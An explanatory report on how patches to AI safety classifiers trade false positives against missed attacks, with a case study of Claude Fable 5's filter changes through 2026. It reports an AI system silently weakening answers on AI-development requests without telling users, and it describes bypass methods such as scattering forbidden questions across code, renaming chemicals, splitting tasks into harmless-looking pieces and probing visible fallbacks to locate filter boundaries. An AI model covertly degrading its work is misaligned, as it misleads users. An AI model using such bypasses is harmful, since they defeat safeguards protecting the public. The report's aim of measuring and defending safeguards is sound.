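# Patching AI safety filters: how fixing false positives can let attacks back in, and how to track net safety across versions

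## What a safety filter does and why it is patched in both directions

A safety filter is an automated system, usually a classifier beside the main AI model, that blocks or reroutes requests and answers it scores as dangerous. The classifier is typically a smaller model that estimates how likely a piece of text is to fall into a forbidden category. AI companies add these filters because training the main model to refuse isn't reliable enough on its own. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, in which Claude, the company's model, stopped 14% of the attacks by itself and more than 95% with classifiers added. The strictest filters cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where dangerous work and ordinary work look much alike.

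Operators keep changing their filters after release. Each change is a patch, whether it is to the training data, the written rules or the list of users who get exceptions. Operators loosen a filter when users complain that it refuses harmless requests, and tighten it when somebody shows that a dangerous request gets through. A patch that loosens the filter may undo an earlier one that tightened it, without the operator noticing.

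### Where the filter sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety filters, sorts them by when they act (before, during or after the model's processing) and by how much text they examine, from a single word fragment to a whole session. The simplest arrangement, which Anthropic used first, has one classifier check the request and another check the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited the gap between the two. Some scattered a forbidden question across a long piece of computer code, so that the request classifier received only harmless fragments. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the answer classifier detected nothing harmful.

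The designers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as the model writes it, together with the request that prompted it. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce this, they built a cascade in which a lightweight first stage scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. A false alarm at the first stage takes some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the designers could set a low threshold for flagging at that stage.

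OpenAI's filter works similarly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, and a second model then compares the content with a written list of threats. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, further classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and can pause an answer midway while the second model checks it. The whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology material and 80.6% of the cyber material in tests. The test sets were deliberately filled with hard, borderline cases, so these figures don't measure the catch rate on live traffic.

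A filter can also check an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a user's computer, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the riskier commands before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, because a persuasive justification could sway its decision.

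### What happens when it fires

The strictest response to a flagged request is to refuse it. A milder one is fallback, in which the system sends the request to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model whose filter is the main present-day example, does this by default in Anthropic's apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that a person never typed can trigger a block.

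For an agent, a block can be even milder. When Claude Code's filter blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds another route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the human. The false-positive rate is therefore a poor measure of the burden on users unless one also knows how much each false positive disrupts their work.

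Some consequences apply to the account and last beyond the request. On its help page for these checks, OpenAI warns that repeated risky-looking requests can temporarily trigger extra checks on everything the account sends to certain models. The company may also restrict or ban accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a setting under which the model itself refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Two people can therefore send the same sentence and get different results, which makes it harder to say how strict the filter is.

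### Two errors and a threshold

A filter can make two kinds of errors. A false positive, or wrong block, is a harmless request that the filter blocks. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful request that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests blocked, and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests let through.

Two settings govern these errors. The scope is the written policy on which requests the filter is meant to block. The threshold is the score above which it blocks. People who argue about false positives often use the term differently because they have different settings in mind. Suppose a virologist asks a harmless question about growing a virus in the lab, and the filter blocks it. If the scope covers most professional virology, the filter is working as designed, but this report still counts the block as a false positive because the request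 was harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive more narrowly, as a block on out-of-scope content. Under that definition, a company could lower its false-positive rate by widening the scope, without unblocking anybody.

Suppose a service receives 10,000,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a month, and its filter has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 2%. The filter wrongly blocks 50,000 requests, correctly blocks 980, and lets 20 harmful ones through. Only about 1.9% of the 50,980 blocked requests are harmful, even though the filter catches 98% of harmful requests. This happens because the base rate of harm is low. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one, so even a small false-positive rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

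Each row of the table shows a different filter applied to the same traffic. The second row is the example just given, and the other rows use invented error rates to show the pattern.

| Filter | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Wrong blocks a month | Misses a month | Harmful share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, lower threshold | 1.0% | 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Starting point | 0.5% | 2% | 50,000 | 20 | 1.9% |
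| Same classifier, higher threshold | 0.1% | 6% | 10,000 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Better classifier | 0.1% | 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 9.0% |

Raising a fixed classifier's threshold blocks fewer requests of every kind, so wrong blocks fall and misses rise (or at best stay level). From the second row to the third, the harmful share of blocks (last column) more than quadruples, but the number of misses triples. Anyone who looks only at blocked requests won't see the added misses and will judge the patch a success.

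Claude Code's two-stage action filter blocks fewer harmless actions than its first stage alone, but misses more harmful ones. The fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower second stage re-examines only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but not block new ones. It cut wrong blocks to 0.4%, but misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The increase on the real cases amounts to only about five actions.

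A classifier that better separates harmless from harmful content can reduce both false positives and missed attacks. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, their older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in it over 695,000 attempts. The final design refused 0.050%, and testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the old rate they would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. Across all three newer designs, testers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence, although the testers' questions and rewards changed along the way. The paper also reports a fall in refusals from 0.38%, but that baseline is the published figure for the 2025 system. The improvement is much smaller when measured against Cunningham and colleagues'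 own build of the older design.

### Bypasses and the safety margin

The miss rate in the example is calculated over a fixed set of harmful requests, but attackers can try again after being blocked. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, an attacker who made fifty attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the more serious danger is that an attacker learns from the failures and finds a method for getting past the filter.

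A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of asking that gets a blocked request past the filter. A narrow bypass unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal bypass works across a whole class of harmful requests. Definitions of "universal" vary. Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of target questions in a field, while OpenAI requires that the technique work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, four participants got through all eight questions, but the company judged only one of them to have used a universal bypass. A claim that testers found no universal bypass is therefore hard to assess without knowing which definition was used.

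Operators can gain some protection by deliberately blocking a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a second benefit. In what Anthropic calls a minor bypass, a user gets only slightly past the filter's boundary, and if the margin is wide, the requests there are harmless.

Trimming the margin could also do damage without anyone noticing. A bypass that used to get only as far as the margin may now reach something dangerous, even if the patch releases only harmless requests on the day it ships and tests on ordinary traffic show no problem. This is an inference from Anthropic's account of the margin, which includes no measurement that confirms it.

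### The patch cycle

Operators are more likely to hear about wrong blocks than about misses. In the worked example, the filter wrongly blocks 50,000 requests a month, and visible notices tell users when this happens. If one in a hundred complains, the operator receives 500 complaints, and Anthropic says it uses such reports to narrow its filters. Wrong blocks also affect public test scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests that ran into Fable 5's safeguards, where the model's score on a graduate-level science exam fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The 20 misses produce no notice, and the users who got what they wanted have no reason to report them.

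So complaints accumulate and the operator loosens the filter. Misses may rise, but nobody sees them until a researcher publishes a bypass or an attacker uses one. The pressure then suddenly reverses, and the operator tightens the filter. Wrong blocks go up, and complaints start to build again. The cycle continues because each patch tends to be judged on the error that prompted it. Two Anthropic announcements from 2026 each give a figure for only one kind of error. In June, Anthropic announced a tighter cyber filter that blocked the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. It said wrong blocks on routine coding would increase, but not by how much. In August, it announced a looser biology filter that reduced fallbacks by about 85%, but gave no miss rate before or after the change. These were separate filters, and the company may well have measured more than it published.

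OpenAI has published scores for both kinds of error in the refusals it trains into its models, which are a separate layer from the filter. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of harmless biology requests that the model did not over-refuse rose from 0.917 to 0.989, while its safety score on severe requests fell from 0.958 to 0.943. With GPT-6 Astra, the severe-request score rose to 0.998 and the harmless-request score fell to 0.978. Each new model improved one score and lowered the other, but Astra scores higher than GPT-5.5 on both.

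Tightening a filter can also make it miss attacks it used to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company strengthened the action filter against attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These new misses are regressions, meaning cases that an earlier version handled correctly and a later one gets wrong. The overall miss rate on this set fell from 12% to 7%, so the patch was a clear net gain on this test despite the regressions.

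### The claim to test

The central claim is that patches made to cut false positives let attacks back in. This nearly follows when the operator raises the blocking threshold and changes nothing else, because every request that passed before still passes, and so do some that were blocked. It is still unclear whether any of the newly allowed requests are harmful, and how many real patches only raise the threshold. A retrained classifier can allow some requests it used to block while blocking others it used to allow, so its net effect can't be worked out in the same way.

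The early history of Anthropic's classifiers shows how hard it can be to tell whether reducing false positives lets attacks back in. About 183 testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype and found no universal bypass, but the prototype refused too many harmless queries. Anthropic revised the system to refuse less, and participants in the public challenge that followed found a universal bypass. The revision may have made the system easier to bypass, but the challenge also drew more attackers, 339 of whom got past at least one question, and had eight questions instead of ten. Either of those differences could also explain the result.

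Better support for the claim would be an attack that fails on the old version, succeeds on the new one, and stops working when the operator reverses the patch. Evidence against it would be patches that clearly reduce wrong blocks without letting attackers succeed more often than they did against a reference version, which is an earlier version kept frozen for comparison. The test has to use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks developed against the current filter, because these can find openings that replaying last year's attacks would miss. A few months without reported problems after the operator loosens the filter prove very little, because attacks that the filter misses tend to go unnoticed.

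## One filter followed through six months of changes: Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had changed its filter at least five times by November. Fable runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to vetted organisations. The filter is the main difference between the two products, so each patch changes how much of Mythos's ability in cybersecurity and biology the public can use.

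| Date in 2026 | Pressure | Change | Published figure for blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release of a more capable model | Launch with a wide safety margin | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 11 June | Protest over hidden limits | Limits on AI-development requests become visible | About 0.03% of traffic affected, estimated before the change |
| 30 June to 1 July | Bypass report and export controls | New cyber classifier | More wrong blocks on routine coding, no figure |
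| 7 August | Blocks on harmless biology questions | New rules and retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Blocks on defensive security work | Fable 5.1, with a narrower cyber scope | About 60% fewer cyber false positives |
| 9 November | Blocks on harmless requests in both fields | Fable 5.2, with updated safeguards | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

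### A wide margin at launch

In its 9 June launch announcement, Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release Claude Fable 5 quickly and safely. One classifier covered hacking in a wide sense, including the scouting that comes before a break-in. Another covered most of biology and chemistry. A third targeted distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, and this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

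Individual rates must have varied widely around that average, because a biologist would have triggered the filter far more often than a novelist. The announcement gives no breakdown by field and no estimate of how many fallbacks affected harmless requests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

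Independent testers triggered the filter on demanding tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the filter diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, the filter diverted about 15% of them. That share is only loosely comparable with the 5% figure, because test tasks aren't typical traffic and the filter changed within weeks of launch.

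Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 gives a baseline for the filter's resistance to attack. The company built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that lacked the usual training to refuse. The attacker had 400 turns to get a target model to complete a short hacking task, and after a block it could return to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The attacker succeeded on 5% of tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their standard cyber filters.

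Human testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a bypass for single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes use it for several steps of an automated attack, but not reliably for a whole one. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the time taken to measure the filter's relative strength.

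Anthropic's launch announcement cites more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing in which no one found a universal bypass. Most of that testing didn't involve Fable 5. In the public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 behind a similar filter and found two narrow bypasses. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so the contests probably understate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

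One of the outside tests suggests that replaying old attacks isn't enough to check a patch. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, had developed an attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. A company that only replayed the original attack would probably have recorded the vulnerability as fixed.

### Hidden limits become visible

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. When it detected such a request, this restriction, unlike the others, weakened Fable's answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

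Researchers found the passage in the system card within hours of the release. According to Goldman, they mainly objected that a user could mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage". Others objected to the restriction itself, whether or not it was hidden. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

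Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days, announcing on 11 June that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. He also quotes Anthropic as saying it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard.

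When a fallback is visible, an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, and so find the filter's boundary. If that boundary lies right next to the dangerous requests, a request that just gets past it will be dangerous. The operator therefore has to set the boundary further out, among harmless requests, which produces more wrong blocks. With a hidden limit, the attacker gets an answer every time and can't easily tell whether the system has weakened it. Anthropic said this had let it target the limit more narrowly, with very few false positives. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's warning that the visible version would produce more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

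The point about probing is sound, since Anthropic's own automated attacker relied on knowing when the filter had blocked it. But secrecy would not have stopped a determined attacker for long, because anyone can compare Fable's answers with another model's. The claim about very few false positives is harder to check. A researcher who got a weakened answer would not have been told about the limit, and might have blamed the model. The 0.03% figure is an estimate of how much traffic the limit would affect, and doesn't measure how often it would be wrong. Anthropic's statements give no false-positive rate for the hidden version or the visible one, so the size of the trade-off remains unknown.

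### The June bypass and the export controls

Within days of launch, a hacker made the first public claim of a bypass, saying that prompts alone had defeated the filter. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company denied that this was a real bypass. Another report had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

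After learning of this report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

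Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, arguing that it gave an attacker nothing new. Its testers tried the same tasks on other models, and several could find the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model they tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit.

Anthropic also maintained that the behaviour was routine defensive work. Programmers search their own code for vulnerabilities so they can fix them, and a short demonstration helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real. On this account, the bypass reached only the safety margin.

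These are good reasons to think that the reported outputs did little harm, but they are weaker evidence about the technique itself. The tests showed that weaker models could handle those vulnerabilities, but an attacker would want to use the technique on harder targets, where the underlying model is far ahead. On a test of writing Firefox exploits, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it describes no trials on harder targets in its post.

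Anthropic's post does not give the government's reasons for the order, only that it came after the report. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the filter before and after the patch and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the case for cutting off every user was weak, but the post includes none of the centre's results.

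To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report. It blocked that specific technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The post doesn't include results for reworded versions of the technique. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own filter stopped requests using this technique, the patch may mostly have changed which model answered them.

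Anthropic also opened a channel for researchers to submit suspected bypasses, and began drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Many users mistook the tighter filter for a less intelligent model when Fable 5 returned in July, according to paddo (2026) in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software blog. Within a day, an outside benchmark firm found that the model hadn't changed, but the classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A complaint that the model has got worse can therefore be a report of false positives, even if the user never mentions the filter.

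### A narrower biology filter

Since launch, the filter had blocked almost every biology question. On 7 August Anthropic announced a replacement that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate blocked from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

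The new version let through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and more of the questions doctors ask about their patients. It still diverted requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists. Anthropic directed them to verified-access programmes.

An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks for every 1,000 before the patch. The cut may have reduced safety very little, because a filter that blocks questions about blood tests has plenty of useless blocks to remove. Anthropic also describes two changes that would affect attackers in opposite ways. The classifier became better at telling harmless biology from dual-use work, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. The boundary also moved into what had been the safety margin, which would make it easier for an attacker to get past the filter.

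Anthropic gave no miss rate or attack results that would separate these effects. It reported only that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

At launch, the system sent blocked biology requests to Opus 4.8, but by August it sent them to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's biological ability and can't help a malicious user as much. But the fallback model still determines what an attacker gets when the filter correctly catches a request, so upgrading it could make the system more dangerous without changing the false-positive rate or the miss rate.

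### Fable 5.1 and the change of scope

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and said it had reduced cybersecurity false positives by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. Anthropic loosened the filter partly by narrowing its scope. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that any user may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source code.

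In June, a technique that got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities counted as a bypass and led to a shutdown of almost three weeks. By September, Anthropic permitted using the model to find vulnerabilities in source code and to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw. The latter is close to what Fable 5 had done in the most serious case in the Amazon report. Anthropic didn't specify in its June post whether the researchers had worked from source code, so the overlap may be partial. Still, the new policy fits the company's earlier claim that this was ordinary defensive work. It also means that the same output might count as a miss in June but not in September.

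The change of scope makes the 60% figure hard to interpret. The earlier rules required Fable 5 to block searches for vulnerabilities in source code, so those blocks weren't false positives under Anthropic's definition. If the company applied the new rules to both versions, it reclassified those blocks as false positives, and some of the improvement came from the rule change alone.

The classifier seems to have improved as well. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as writing secure code or repairing a known flaw. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. The system card doesn't give each cause's share of the overall reduction. It also compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before the July classifier added more wrong blocks, so people using the July version may have noticed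 a larger change.

Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for it because the underlying model had become better at hacking. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. He attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks that involved no hacking.

The evidence on attacks is better for this patch than for the August one. Anthropic ran its automated attacker against both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and describes the two as "comparably robust". It had removed two tasks from the test since June, added seven and upgraded the grader, so it needed to rerun Fable 5 to replace the 5% success rate from launch as a baseline. The attacker adapted to each filter and both models faced the same tasks, which is close to a proper comparison with a reference version. However,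 the system card doesn't make clear whether Fable 5 ran with its launch filter or the stricter July one, and matching the July filter would be a stronger result.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from it alone. The firm reported 11 possible breaks, one of which was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and didn't give the model the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a weaker second model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided.

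10a Labs, another testing firm, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan tried 200 harmful or dual-use questions and extracted useful information on two, both dual-use.

The ten split-up tasks suggest how narrowing a filter's scope could reduce safety somewhat. The more defensive work a filter permits, the more harmless-looking pieces an attacker can collect and assemble elsewhere. The system card does not report a test of the same ten sequences on Fable 5, which would have shown whether the September patch made this easier. If Fable 5 had answered them too, the new scope would have made no difference to these attacks.

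### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing across Anthropic's chat, coding and office products, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

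In September the company had counted false positives, but it was now counting all blocks, including correct ones. Blocks can fall because the classifier improved, the rules became narrower or the model's users changed. The users may have changed in this case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the company had recently expanded the programmes through which organisations can apply for Mythos. Security professionals who moved to Mythos would have taken some of the most frequently blocked requests with them. This would affect the comparison only if Anthropic measured the two versions on different traffic.

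For the same reason, multiplying the two 60% reductions in cybersecurity would not give a reliable total. The biology figures are more comparable, because fallbacks and blocks both count the times the filter intervened. The Fable 5.1 system card says that the model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. If that means the August version, a cut of 85% followed by one of 40% would leave roughly 9% of the biology blocks from before August, assuming similar traffic throughout.

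Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Pogorelec gives exact percentages for blocks but no figure for this claim. It may well be correct, since the company had already found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as its predecessor. But tracking robustness across several versions requires comparing each one with the same baseline. If each new filter were slightly weaker than the last, by less than the test could detect, Anthropic could truthfully report no measurable change every time while the total loss kept growing.

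### Attacks after each loosening

Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and its June and August posts, document no attack that failed before a loosening and worked after it. Such attacks may still exist. Anthropic published each system card on the day of the release, so the cards would not include later discoveries. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic states that it had found no critical-severity bypass for Fable 5 or 5.1. A bypass counts as critical only if it is easy to find, easy to use and effective across many kinds of attack.

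The Amazon researchers bypassed the launch version of the filter, before Anthropic loosened it for biology or cybersecurity. This was the only bypass that changed the filter's history. Anthropic had deliberately given the launch version a wider margin than any earlier model had. That margin may have kept the result harmless, as Anthropic argues, but it didn't prevent the bypass or the shutdown.

Meanwhile, the model behind the filter kept improving. Mythos 5.1 wrote working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of attempts, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searching for vulnerabilities. An attacker who gets past the filter on Fable 5.2 therefore reaches a model that is better at hacking than the one behind the filter in June, so each missed attack could do more damage even if the filter misses the same share.

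The model's own refusals also changed slightly. Anthropic tested both versions without the filter on harmful requests from 16 policy areas. Without any added instructions, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.94% of them and Fable 5.1 to 94.67%, so developers who built on the model this way got a slightly more permissive one. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the other recent models came from questions about illegal drugs. With the instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its chat app, the scores were almost identical, at 99.54% and 99.53%, and wrong refusals fell from 0.59% to 0.34%.

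## Reading complaints and incident reports before changing anything

Most of the changes to Fable 5's filter followed complaints about wrong blocks or a report of a bypass. Such reports show an operator what kinds of request the filter gets wrong, but the operator has to label a sample of ordinary traffic to find out how often this happens. When someone reports a bypass, the operator instead has to reproduce it and work out what it would give an attacker.

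### Why complaints don't measure the false-positive rate

The number of complaints depends on how many harmless requests the filter blocks and how many of the people affected complain. In the earlier example, the filter received 10,000,000 harmless requests a month, and one in a hundred wrong blocks led to a complaint, for a total of 500 complaints. If the operator puts a report button beside the notice and the share rises to three in a hundred, the same filter will produce 1,500 complaints. If the operator makes the notice harder to see, complaints will fall or change their subject, as when users decided in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent.

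The people who complain aren't typical either. A novelist who runs into the filter once will probably reword the request without complaining, while a security researcher who runs into it all day has good reason to write in and may also have an audience. In Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter post from July 2026, a security practitioner describes asking Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks and having the filter send the request to Opus 4.8. This is evidence that the filter can block a literature search, but it is still only one false positive, however many people read about it.

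Repeat reports inflate the count further. A program that retries a blocked request every minute produces 1,440 blocks in a day, and perhaps as many automatic reports, all about the same request. Operators should count distinct accounts and distinct requests as well as complaints.

Some complaints come from people the filter was right to block. The example filter blocks 980 harmful requests a month. If the people who send them complain ten times as often as other blocked users, they file 98 of the 598 complaints, or about 16%, although harmful requests make up only 1.9% of blocks. Requests unblocked because of complaints would then be more than eight times as likely to be harmful as requests unblocked at random.

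Even an honest complaint can be hard to label. In a July post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The filter is meant to block everything in the first two. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and testing a client's network by breaking into it, which security professionals do every day. Anthropic says that whether such work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A reviewer usually can't tell that from the text of a request.

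Labelling rules can change the measured error rate more than a patch does. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to keep its customer-facing agents to their intended tasks. Some of the test messages combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, and the filter blocked 92.2% of these. Its false-positive rate was 17.1% when the researchers labelled the mixed messages as ones it should allow, and 3.6% when they labelled them as ones it should block, although the filter's decisions were the same.

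Reviewers therefore need a third label for requests they can't settle from the text, and the operator should calculate the false-positive rate with and without those requests. If 200 of 1,000 sampled blocked requests get this label, the example filter's rate could be 0.4% or 0.5%. Labelling more requests won't narrow that gap, because it comes from a disagreement about policy.

### Estimating both error rates from samples

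Dashboards usually show the share of traffic that a filter blocks. Pal and colleagues point out that neither this share nor the rate at which two versions of a filter disagree is an error rate. Blocks and disagreements can help identify requests worth examining, but measuring an error rate requires independent labels.

To estimate the false-positive rate, the operator of the example filter draws 1,000 requests at random from the month's 50,980 blocks and has reviewers label them. On average, the reviewers will find 19 harmful requests and 981 harmless ones. Applying that proportion to all the blocks gives about 50,000 wrong blocks, with a 95% range of roughly 49,500 to 50,400. Dividing by 10,000,000 harmless requests gives a false-positive rate between 0.495% and 0.504%. The range is this narrow with only 1,000 labels because nearly every blocked request is harmless.

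The same method fails on allowed traffic. Only 20 of the 9,950,020 allowed requests are misses, or about one in 500,000, so a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. If a random sample of *n* requests contains no misses, misses could still make up as much as about 3/*n* of allowed traffic, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 1,000, that limit is 0.3%, or nearly 30,000 misses.

Sampling most heavily from the allowed requests that the filter scored highest works better, since those came closest to being blocked. Suppose that 12 of the 20 misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring allowed requests, and the other eight are scattered through the rest. The operator labels 5,000 requests from each group. Each harmful request found in a group then counts as *N*/*n* harmful requests, where *N* is the size of the group and *n* is the number labelled. The table shows a typical result.

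| Group | Requests | Harmful requests (unknown to the operator) | Labelled | Harmful requests found | 95% range for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 50,980 | 980 | 1,000 | 19 | 590 to 1,500 |
| Allowed, highest scores | 10,000 | 12 | 5,000 | 6 | 7 to 22 |
| Allowed, all others | 9,940,020 | 8 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 to 6,000 |

Each of the six misses found represents two, so the operator estimates 12 misses and a miss rate of about 1.2%, compared with a true rate of 2%. Based on the ends of the ranges in the table, the miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 91%. The operator still knows very little about the miss rate after 11,000 labels, even though they have measured the false-positive rate almost exactly.

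Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the low-scoring requests. To rule out more than 100 misses among them, reviewers would have to label about 300,000 and find none. They would also have to be extremely accurate. If they mistook one harmless request in 1,000 for a harmful one, they would report about five misses in their sample of 5,000. Scaled up, that gives an estimate of nearly 10,000 misses in a group that actually contains eight.

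A successful bypass also gets a low score, so weighting the sample by the filter's own scores tends to leave out the most important attacks. The operator can reduce this problem by ranking the traffic with a different model. Pal and colleagues use a stronger model as a judge, and give it the policy and the conversation but not the filter's decision. People then review the cases where the judge and the filter disagree, along with a sample of those where the two agree. The operator can also check accounts that received several blocks and then got a similar request through.

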